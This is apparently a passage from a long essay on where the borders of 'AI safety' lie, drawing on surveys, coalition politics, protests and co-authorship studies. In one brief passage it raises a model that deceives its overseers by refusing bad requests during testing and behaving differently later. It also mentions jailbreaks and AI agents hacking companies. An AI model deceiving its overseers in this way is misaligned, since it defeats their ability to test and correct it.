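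One review covered 383 papers, found by searching two research databases up to November 2023 and following up citations from influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes.

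Some of this breadth comes from the search, which gathered AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that cited a need for safe AI as a motive, but they left out forums such as LessWrong and most work that had not been peer reviewed, where extinction is probably discussed more. The range of topics is also mostly within engineering. This supports grouping work to prevent catastrophes with work to prevent malfunctions, which hardly anyone opposes, but it gives little support for adding rules on offensive cartoons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh predict that a broader framing could bring more funding and support, but a review of papers can't test that.

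### Whether shared methods justify a shared name

Developers use much the same procedure to make a model refuse the pathogen request and the cartoon request. They train it on examples of good replies. Then people, or another AI system, judge its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers may also filter what users type and what the model writes.

The overlap extends beyond refusals. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from the ethics and safety communities, which rarely engage with each other's positions. Both communities study jailbreaking, red-teaming, and how to teach human values to a model. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argues that interdisciplinary research on "responsible AI" produced the most effective safety tools, including algorithmic audits and a form of red-teaming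 adapted from cybersecurity. But shared tools are weak evidence that two fields need a shared name, since cybersecurity and fairness research both use red teams without needing one.

The procedure also leaves open what the model should refuse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two communities' work overlaps most directly on this problem, where safety researchers supply the training techniques and ethics researchers ask whose values those techniques should serve. Some of the more hostile papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target, which matters a great deal for the cartoon but little for the pathogen.

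Refusals to give instructions for making a pathogen also need to be more reliable than refusals to draw insulting cartoons. If one jailbreak attempt in a thousand succeeds, it adds a few cartoons to the many that already exist, but one usable set of pathogen instructions could be a disaster. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, and Albergotti mentions research by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety suggesting that this "unlearning" might work better than policing a chatbot's answers.

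Refusal training does even less about loss of control. A model that deceived its overseers could refuse every bad request during testing and behave differently later. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers doubt that watching a model's behavior will be enough to rule this out. Shared methods are a good reason for the two communities to share conferences and read each other's papers, but a poor reason to give the public one label for both kinds of work, since most people will never see the methods and will judge the work by what it stops them from doing.

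### How a bundle could add supporters

One can argue for grouping the harms on political grounds even if they don't resemble each other. Kasirzadeh argues that a broader agenda makes coalitions easier to build, because experts in security, ethics and engineering see their expertise recognized in it. She also thinks that visible short-term benefits can legitimize long-term spending on existential risk.

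Everyday harms can give people a reason to care about AI bills that might otherwise seem remote. In December 2025, a group of New York parents, some of whom had lost children to harms from chatbots and social media, wrote to the state's governor in support of the RAISE Act, a bill requiring the largest AI developers to test for catastrophic risks and report dangerous failures. Their letter lists a model that encourages children to harm themselves alongside one that helps make bioweapons (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, says in a press release that it organized the letter with the group ParentsTogether and that more than 150 parents signed.

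Groups can then trade support, each backing a demand that matters more to its partner than to itself. The parents might use their moral authority to support testing for bioweapons, and biosecurity experts might testify for rules on chatbots and children. The letter shows only the parents' half of this trade. It also concerns danger to users, which is much less divisive than offensive speech.

Finally, an institution built for one harm can serve another. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential reporting system for AI incidents, modelled on aviation's database of near misses. An office that collected reports about chatbots and self-harm would already have contacts inside AI companies when it needed reports about models evading human control. She compares this to how early aircraft inspections developed over decades into strict airworthiness rules. Some expertise wouldn't carry over, though, because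 understanding teenagers' mental health doesn't equip an investigator to judge whether instructions for a pathogen would work.

### The London march

On February 28, 2026, several hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK, which wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, and several smaller partners.

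On an early event page, PauseAI called the march an "AI Safety March" and demanded that chief executives endorse a pause in principle, to take effect if every other company also paused and independent auditors checked. A later version of the page called it the "March Against the Machines" and advertised a coalition of groups with different concerns. In a press release on the day of the march, PauseAI (2026) described it as the largest AI safety protest ever and repeated the demand for a pause. The partners marched together without "safety" in the title, and PauseAI still used the word in its own publicity.

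Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at the march at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the day, including those at a discussion afterward. A PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers worried about data centers and water, and three picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI was copying their community's work. PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down.

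Pull the Plug says on its *About Us* page that it is not against AI. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions. An assembly might choose a pause, or stricter copyright law without restrictions on the most powerful models.

The march was much bigger than PauseAI's previous one, but concern about AI may have been rising anyway, so it's hard to say how much the coalition added. PauseAI's later growth came more from fear of catastrophe. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that PauseAI's rally on November 21 drew around 1,000 people.

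Two weeks later, hundreds of people joined another March Against the Machines, held by Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion (Murden, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and invited people to join climate, anti-racist or trade union blocs. It did not mention extinction. The catastrophic message drew the larger crowd that autumn, though news about rogue agents had given PauseAI an advantage it lacked in February.

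### A worked example

Crowd size measures how many people an agenda attracts but not how many it puts off, and both numbers matter. Suppose 450 of 1,000 voters support a bill requiring safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons. The other 550 don't, mostly because they haven't thought about it. The bill's sponsors are considering adding a second issue.

They might add protections against chatbots that encourage self-harm. If a fifth of the 550 non-supporters join because of this and 4% of the 450 supporters leave, the bill gains 110 and loses 18, and support rises to 542, a majority. Or they might add a rule against cartoons that mock religious minorities. If a tenth of the non-supporters join and a fifth of the supporters leave, the bill gains 55 and loses 90, and support falls to 415. The table applies the same percentages to a bioweapons bill that starts with 800 supporters.

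| Supporters at the start | Added issue | Join | Leave | Supporters at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Self-harm protections | 110 | 18 | 542 |
| 450 | Cartoon rule | 55 | 90 | 415 |
| 800 | Self-harm protections | 40 | 32 | 808 |
| 800 | Cartoon rule | 20 | 160 | 660 |

Let *S* be the number of original supporters among *N* voters, *j* the share of the other voters who join, and *l* the share of supporters who leave. Adding the issue gains support when *j*(*N* − *S*) is greater than *lS*. With 450 original supporters among 1,000 voters, the addition can gain support even if *j* is slightly smaller than *l*. With 800, *j* has to be more than four times as large as *l*. A broad agenda can therefore add the most support when few people support work on catastrophes for its own sake. If a bioweapons bill is already popular, even an addition that drives no one away gains little support,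 and a contested one can lose a lot.

The totals also don't show how support is split between parties. Suppose the voters belong to two parties of 500 people, and each party starts with 225 supporters of the bioweapons bill. If everyone who joins because of the cartoon rule is in one party and everyone who leaves is in the other, support rises to 280 (56%) in the first party and falls to 135 (27%) in the second, even though the total drops by only 35. If 100 people had joined instead of 55, the total would have risen slightly, but the gap between the parties would have been even wider, which would hurt a bill that needs votes from both.

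These figures measure the effect of adding an issue to a bill. A shared name alone would presumably change fewer people's support in either direction, since they would first have to notice the name.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that separation could also divide people. It cites research suggesting that conflicts escalate more easily when people sort themselves into exclusive camps. When opinions are more mixed, each group contains some "surprising validators", whose unexpected views help it understand the other side. A civil rights lawyer who worries about bioweapons might be one. The paper also finds a lot of common ground between the camps, including support for stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. This is a good reason for the camps to keep talking but a weaker one for a common name,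 since the lawyer can worry about both problems even if they have different names.

### Influence and priorities

A larger coalition can still do little about catastrophes. Suppose opponents of the bill with 542 supporters offer to pass the self-harm protections alone. The 110 people who joined for those protections would have what they wanted, and the bioweapons safeguards would be back to 450 supporters at best. The sponsors could insist on a single vote for the whole package, but then they risk losing the popular self-harm protections too, and the parents may not forgive them.

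Groups can also stay separate and cooperate only on particular occasions, as PauseAI and Pull the Plug did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a platform without confronting their disagreements. They think this can help groups build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators, but they warn that members may use each other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own priorities.

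Some advocates of a broad agenda openly want different priorities. Kasirzadeh doesn't think policymakers should treat extinction from superintelligent AI as their most urgent concern, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes has no more merit than other ways of reducing harm. For anyone who disagrees, the case for a broad agenda depends partly on what share of a larger budget would go to work on catastrophes. If broadening the agenda turned $10 million for that work into $30 million for everything, funding for work on catastrophes would grow only if it received more than a third of the total.

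It may also be unclear what a broad field should do first, since every harm qualifies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under their definition, catastrophes don't get priority automatically but will still come first if work on them prevents the most harm.

For making that comparison, the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing all seven crew members. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit based on commercial aviation, where he estimates one serious accident in about 10 million flights. He wants one inclusive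 community to work on short-term and long-term risks together, so he sees no conflict between having a broad agenda and ranking the risks within it.

His rule easily ranks the pathogen above the cartoon, but it is less useful when people disagree about whether a disaster is possible at all. Bristow and colleagues suggest that this disagreement is one of the root differences between the camps, because people on the ethics side tend to think uncontrollable AI has a negligible chance of appearing in the foreseeable future. Price would answer that they need to be extremely sure of that before dismissing the risk. The camps also differ in their values. One mainly wants to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and the other gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Both could sincerely rank projects by merit and produce very different lists. A safety institute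 with a broad mandate would have to choose between those lists whenever it set a budget, and its choice might depend on which party had appointed its director.

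## How researchers draw the borders of the field

Supporters of narrow and broad definitions of "AI safety" both argue mainly from the nature of the problems. Yudkowsky thinks extinction and unfair loan decisions are different problems, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by what its projects have in common. Sociologists of science would add that experts draw borders for their own benefit, to gain authority and money or to exclude groups they find embarrassing. If this is happening in AI safety, better arguments about the problems won't settle the dispute over what the name should cover.

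### Boundary work

The standard account of this behavior is the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else, and some had given up. Gieryn noticed that people still draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, for example, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. He studied how scientists draw the line in public by picking out certain features of science and using them to label other people's work as non-science.

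He connects this boundary work with three goals. Experts who want to expand into another profession's territory contrast their methods with those of the people already there. Experts who want to expel rivals call them amateurs or pseudoscientists. And experts who want to protect their autonomy blame outsiders for any harm that comes from their work, so that nobody has a reason to regulate them.

Gieryn's example of expulsion is phrenology, which claimed to judge people's character from the bumps on their skulls. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, its best-known champion, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that phrenology was too vague to test, that its supporters appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts, and that religious ambitions had corrupted their judgment. Combe replied that the experts had made up their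 minds in advance, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and he couldn't get a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Other scientists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

The anatomists had real scientific objections to phrenology, but Gieryn suggests that it could also have provoked a religious backlash against other scientists, because it explained religious feeling by the size of an organ in the brain. By expelling the phrenologists, the anatomists may have reassured churchmen that genuine scientists were not to blame for such claims. People who want a separate name for work on catastrophes hope for similar protection from anger about content rules. Gieryn doesn't show that a backlash was coming, though, so the case illustrates the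 motive better than it shows that expulsion works.

The physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public funding of science in Victorian Britain, called science practical and factual when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and pure when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were accurate, and Tyndall used whichever helped him at the time. AI safety also has several accurate descriptions. Someone could sincerely present it as engineering to one audience and as social justice to another, so the field's border can shift without the sabotage that Yudkowsky suspected.

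### Boundary objects

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied how people cooperate when they don't agree, using the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, as their case. The participants all had their own concerns. *Boundary Objects*, an online summary of the case, lists the participants as the museum's director, its main patron, university administrators, and the amateur collectors and trappers who supplied specimens.

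According to Star and Griesemer, these groups worked together partly because they standardized their methods and partly because they shared "boundary objects", which are "adaptable to different viewpoints" but stay recognizable to everyone who uses them. For instance, two groups might use maps with the same outline, but one group marks campsites and the other marks habitats.

Wang applies this idea to "AI safety", but the comparison with the museum is imperfect because the museum's contributors shared methods as well as flexible objects. A legislator, a bias researcher and a biosecurity expert who all use the phrase have no agreed procedure for deciding what it covers.

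If Gieryn is right, a broad label's credibility depends on the subjects it covers. Experts should welcome a new subject while it brings money or authority and disown it once it attracts attacks. Researchers who work on pathogens could then want rules against offensive cartoons excluded from AI safety, much as phrenology was excluded from science. If "AI safety" is a boundary object, however, it can stay credible among groups that disagree, as long as each can use its own meaning in its own work. Problems would arise when someone has to choose one meaning, such as when a safety institute sets its budget.

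The claim that researchers are doing boundary work is hard to disprove, because widening the field can count as expansion and narrowing it as expulsion, both of which are boundary work. It is more useful to check whether researchers who study the same problem fall on the same side of the border. If they don't, something other than the problem is separating them, though it could just as easily be their training as their self-interest.

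### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped collaborations among AI researchers. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classified papers and authors by how many of their keywords came from each list, and linked authors who had written papers together. To keep the network manageable, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

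Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same camp. If the two camps were the same size and people chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels among the authors, they almost never got a figure as high as 83.1%.

The gap between safety and ethics researchers may be smaller than this suggests, because 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own camp. These figures imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, which matches the headline figure of 83.1% overall. The calculation uses only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the authors who used both lists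 or assigned them to a camp. If they left them out, the headline figure covers only the half of the network at the two ends of the field.

They also measured indirect links by counting how many pairs of authors were within five steps of each other, where each step leads from one co-author to the next. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were that close, compared with 21.5% after shuffling the labels. The share was 23.6% for pairs within safety but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were less closely connected to each other than to safety researchers. The network looks more like a fairly close safety community beside a scattered ethics one than like two closed, rival camps.

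The study is least informative about content rules because it splits them between safety and ethics. "Hate speech" and "content moderation" are ethics keywords, while "guardrails" and "safety filters" are safety keywords. The instructions to the language model use a paper on making models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of a safety paper. A paper on getting an image generator to refuse the cartoon could therefore count as safety, ethics or both, depending on its wording.

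### How definitions move the border

Silva and Oduro warn of a similar weakness in *Whose Safety?*. They told their language models to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of highly capable models. They therefore call the finding that research on race belongs to ethics "partly true by construction".

To get around this, they added three measures that they consider independent of the classification. The first is a count of safety papers that mention race. Only 8 of the 2,182 do, 6 of them just as an attribute in a dataset. This count isn't really independent, because the rule had already put most papers on bias outside the safety category. The other two measures, of vocabulary and of where papers appear, avoid this problem. They found almost no papers that describe racial harm in safety terms, and 55% of the race-focused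 papers came from three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers.

Silva and Oduro also compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's, using 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classified another 63% of the papers labeled safety as reliability or general machine learning, and the remaining 10% as ethics. The two teams therefore disagreed much more about the border between safety and ordinary engineering than about the border between safety and ethics.

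Some papers in the study suggest that people label the same subject differently. Several found that toxicity filters, or training meant to align models with human values, harmed Black users or other racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers use these tools, yet the papers present the faults as ethics problems. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. That is possible, but the researchers who found these faults may simply have used methods for measuring fairness and sent their papers to conferences whose reviewers understood those methods.

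### What researchers say about each other

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why safety and ethics research so rarely involves human participants. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did, and they saw less advantage in studying people. Still, one interviewee said "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and respondents from different disciplines largely agreed about how risky four scenarios were. They rated both biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks.

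This suggests that researchers are divided more by their training than by their beliefs about which problems matter. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two camps together, so they probably missed the people who dislike each other most. A survey of 93 people could also fail to detect moderate disagreements.

A few interviews show people protecting their standing in the way Gieryn described. One technical researcher avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as "woman" research. A doctoral student slipped social questions into a project that had to look like ordinary AI research because the student's adviser cared only about benchmarks and building more powerful AI.

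Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) explain in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* how the narrower safety community could develop its own standards. They trace the community's epistemic culture, or shared way of producing and judging knowledge, to three ideas: effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk, and AI safety itself. The community developed and spread these ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

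Most of these channels don't need the approval of a university or journal, so the community could decide for itself what counted as safety work, whereas Combe needed institutions that his opponents controlled. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The distrust may be mutual. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that safety people are probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they think much of the good research hasn't come from there.

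### Four forms of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified four ways the safety and ethics communities deal with each other, and they used a language model to sort papers into these categories.

| Form | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Possible cost | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Brings disputes about evidence and authority into the open | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
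| Disengagement | Stay out of the dispute | Protects funding from political polarization | Leaves stereotypes unchallenged | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share venues but keep separate agendas | Allows broad coalitions | Neglects problems that need both sides | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Work on shared problems and state disagreements openly | Produces joint methods and policy proposals | May weaken proposals or blur useful differences | 59 |

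The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Low scores on both counted as disengagement, and 95.4% of papers had them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused. An engineer writing about noisy training data may have had no reason to mention ethics.

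The numbers for the other three forms are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their first scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check of the model's scoring.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side, which fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to be quiet come from ethics researchers. One possible explanation, based on Gieryn's theory, is that ethics researchers have more to lose if "safety" becomes the name for serious work on AI. But anyone who sincerely believes that extinction is a distraction also has a reason to say so, regardless of how it affects their career.

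The papers overlap more in subject than in argument. Even among disengaged safety papers, 28% of the assigned topics came from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of ethics topics. Both communities study misleading benchmarks, undisclosed training data and weak governance, but they usually use different methods and have different harms in mind. Subject matter therefore only partly explains the border between them, and the evidence points more clearly to training and professional networks than to a struggle for power.

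None of the four forms requires a particular name. Researchers can bridge their differences while calling their fields "safety" and "ethics", or ignore each other even if they share one name. A common label might make it easier for them to meet, but these studies can't show whether it does.

### Standing with funders and governments

A narrow definition of the field might help researchers win funding, because funders would know exactly what they are paying for. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that the conference meant to unite the camps still leaned toward safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Bo and colleagues also point to grant programs, including one from OpenAI, that mainly asked for technical work. They think such wording discourages researchers from proposing studies of people.

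But funding may have created the border. If funders who worry about catastrophes offer grants for "safety", researchers have an incentive to call whatever the grants cover "safety". The border may also be loosening, since an interviewee who reviews grant applications saw some movement toward funding sociotechnical work.

Safety researchers' publications also cover more than the mission that attracts donors. In Silva and Oduro's study, 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, and hardly any dealt mainly with the catastrophic topics that Silva and Oduro singled out. A method for making refusals harder to evade can protect against requests involving pathogens as well as those involving cartoons, so its inventor could truthfully describe it as catastrophe prevention to one funder and as content safety to another.

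Gieryn found scientists doing something similar in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to stop militarily useful research from reaching the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued that basic university research should stay free of controls because it was quite different from the technology the Soviets were acquiring. It also reminded legislators that basic research was essential for new technology and deserved more money. The panel defined science narrowly to avoid regulation and more broadly to ask for support. Even so, by early 1983 the administration was reviewing how to control some scientific papers.

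Experts who advise governments have another reason to prefer a narrow border. A passage collected by STS Infrastructures describes how later scholars used Gieryn's idea to study scientists who advise regulators and must separate scientific tasks from political ones. Measuring whether a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen looks scientific, but deciding whether it should draw the cartoon looks political. An institute that does only the first can more easily present itself as neutral. This is a plausible advantage, but none of the studies described here compares the budgets or survival of narrow and broad institutes.

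### The people a narrow border leaves out

Defining AI safety narrowly to avoid political trouble can also exclude people whose work would be useful. For example, researchers can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen by running an uplift study, a trial that compares what people achieve with and without AI. Bo and colleagues report that researchers struggle to set realistic tasks in these trials. Social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction have worked on this problem for years, but the people who run uplift studies rarely use their research. In this case, a narrow idea of who does safety research could weaken the evidence about catastrophic harms.

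But these experts can help without joining a field called AI safety. A biosecurity team could hire a psychologist to design its trial and leave the cartoon to somebody else.

The excluded group could also be the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* appeared after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety insiders condemned. It argued that a technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could have turned people's anxiety and anger into political action. One attack can't show that a broader movement would have prevented it, and a movement can recruit ordinary people without taking on new issues.

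### From academic credibility to public legitimacy

The studies of papers and co-authors cover only experts. Public quarrels between researchers may reach voters, but a lack of joint papers probably won't.

Gieryn's cases show that academic and public standing can be only loosely connected. The anatomists never accepted Combe as a scientist, but he lobbied successfully for programs to rehabilitate prisoners. He proposed to identify prisoners' innate abilities by feeling their skulls, and argued that they should train for work that suited those abilities.

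Tyndall had the opposite experience. He held a leading scientific post in London and advised the British government on lighting its lighthouses. He wanted more fundamental research, while the engineers thought they already knew enough. Officials followed the engineers, who had high positions in government and a record of building lighthouses that withstood the sea. Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

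## What surveys and message tests show

Most voters don't care how researchers define AI safety, and they may group AI's harms quite differently. Surveys can show whether people treat catastrophic and content harms as one problem, and experiments can show whether hearing about one changes what they want done about the other. Many of the studies come from groups that want AI regulated and are looking for the best way to ask for it. Hardly any cover rules on offensive output, such as those that make a model refuse to draw a cartoon, even though a backlash against such rules is what people focused on catastrophic risks fear most.

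### What people mean by safe AI

For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling firm Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Asked to explain in their own words, they mostly said that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it isn't controlled and regulated enough. Offensive pictures and annoying refusals were not among the main reasons. Inaccuracy doesn't fit either the catastrophic or the content category, and misuse could fit either, since it could mean causing a plague or making a fake nude.

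Some pollsters group different AI harms into one category. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans about business, reported which concerns supporters of a pause in AI development would most want addressed. Data privacy and security came first, with 21%. A single category covering AI safety, loss of control and AI causing harm came second, with 20%, so it's impossible to tell whether those people were worried about catastrophic harms such as pathogens or content harms such as insults.

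*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to separating the two kinds of harm. The respondents were 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans, recruited from online panels in March 2024 with quotas for traits such as age and sex. They rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

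| Feature | What respondents read, in brief | US mean | German mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reliable information based on data | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | Measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Bias mitigation | Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Aspirational output | Encouraging positive values and an ideal view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

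The safety item has the same defect as JUST Capital's category. Instructions for a pathogen are dangerous, abuse images are illegal, and many people would call the cartoon harmful, so a high score could reflect concern about any of the three. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe safety-oriented changes to output as largely uncontroversial, but their item might have scored lower if it had mentioned offensive speech.

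Americans rated bias mitigation only 0.11 points below safety, a tiny difference given that individual answers typically vary by more than 1.5 points. The US fieldwork ran from March 1 to 6, soon after Google's pictures of Black founding fathers made news, so the small gap suggests that the episode did not turn Americans against correcting bias in general. They were much less supportive of aspirational output, which is closer to what Google's critics complained about. Many people seem to distinguish between treating groups fairly and showing society as somebody thinks it ought to be.

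Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany rated all four features higher than other people did. People who strongly supported free speech were also slightly more favorable to safety measures and bias mitigation, although earlier research on social media had often found the opposite. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think a machine's output deserves the same protection as human speech. If so, chatbot rules might attract less anger than rules on what people may post. But the survey asked people what they wanted as customers, and someone who prefers a polite chatbot can still oppose a law that requires one.

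The word "safety" seems popular. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. If proposals with a certain feature win more often, that feature must make them more attractive.

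Proposals that put safety first won roughly 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. This gap of about 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. People on the left and right did not differ in this preference. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the group that legislators and their advisers come from, favored safety less strongly than everyone else.

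The experiment treated safety as a single feature, though, and applied it to AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Respondents may have pictured a wrongful arrest or an uncontrolled weapon, and nothing prompted them to think of a chatbot refusing a request. Still, the results make it harder to argue that most people already view the word "safety" negatively, at least when the alternative is "innovation".

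### Whether extinction distracts people from present harms

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction are partly making a claim about how people think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this claim directly, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

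Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. With so many participants, the study would very likely have detected a large drop. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

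*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, uses this result to support the broader claim in its title. The two worries don't seem to be substitutes, as the post says. But they would be complements only if reading about extinction made people more worried about bias, and the main result is only that it didn't make them less worried.

The experiments are also weak evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says the findings count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but don't settle what happens to policy agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented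 harms less visible. The experimental findings and this argument could both be true, because a funder can move its budget to catastrophic risk while voters stay just as worried about discrimination.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings offer only limited reassurance to people who fear a backlash against content rules. The study used headlines about harms such as bias, but the feared backlash is against the rules themselves, which people encounter when an AI refuses a request for a cartoon, for example. Participants saw no irritating refusals of this kind, and the study was designed to measure their concern about harms, not whether they considered the rules legitimate.

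### Which warnings might make people act

A broad agenda can attract new supporters only if some harms motivate people to act more than others do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to make AI risk a public priority, and their co-authors work for a communications agency and a think tank.

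The survey used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, while those about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average.

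The gap between weapons and extinction messages matters for the dispute over names because people who want a separate name for catastrophic work usually intend it to cover both. In this test, the two appealed to somewhat different audiences, and a campaign about AI-made pathogens may not have the same problem as a campaign about AI killing everyone.

Forced choices can rank messages but can't measure how persuasive each one is, because some theme has to finish last even if all six would persuade people. There was also no control group that answered the same questions without reading any messages. None of the six themes covers offensive output. The messages about children concern a danger to users, which is the part of content policy that parents in both parties are most likely to support.

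Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, used a stronger design, a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, lost jobs, algorithmic bias, surveillance and extinction. The group reports in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) that environmental impacts were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction again ranked last. Willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear or anxiety.

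Randomization makes the comparison between arguments more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether anger makes people readier to act. The argument may have made angry people readier to act, or people who anger easily may already have been more willing to act. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument, which is often too few to detect a difference of less than about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

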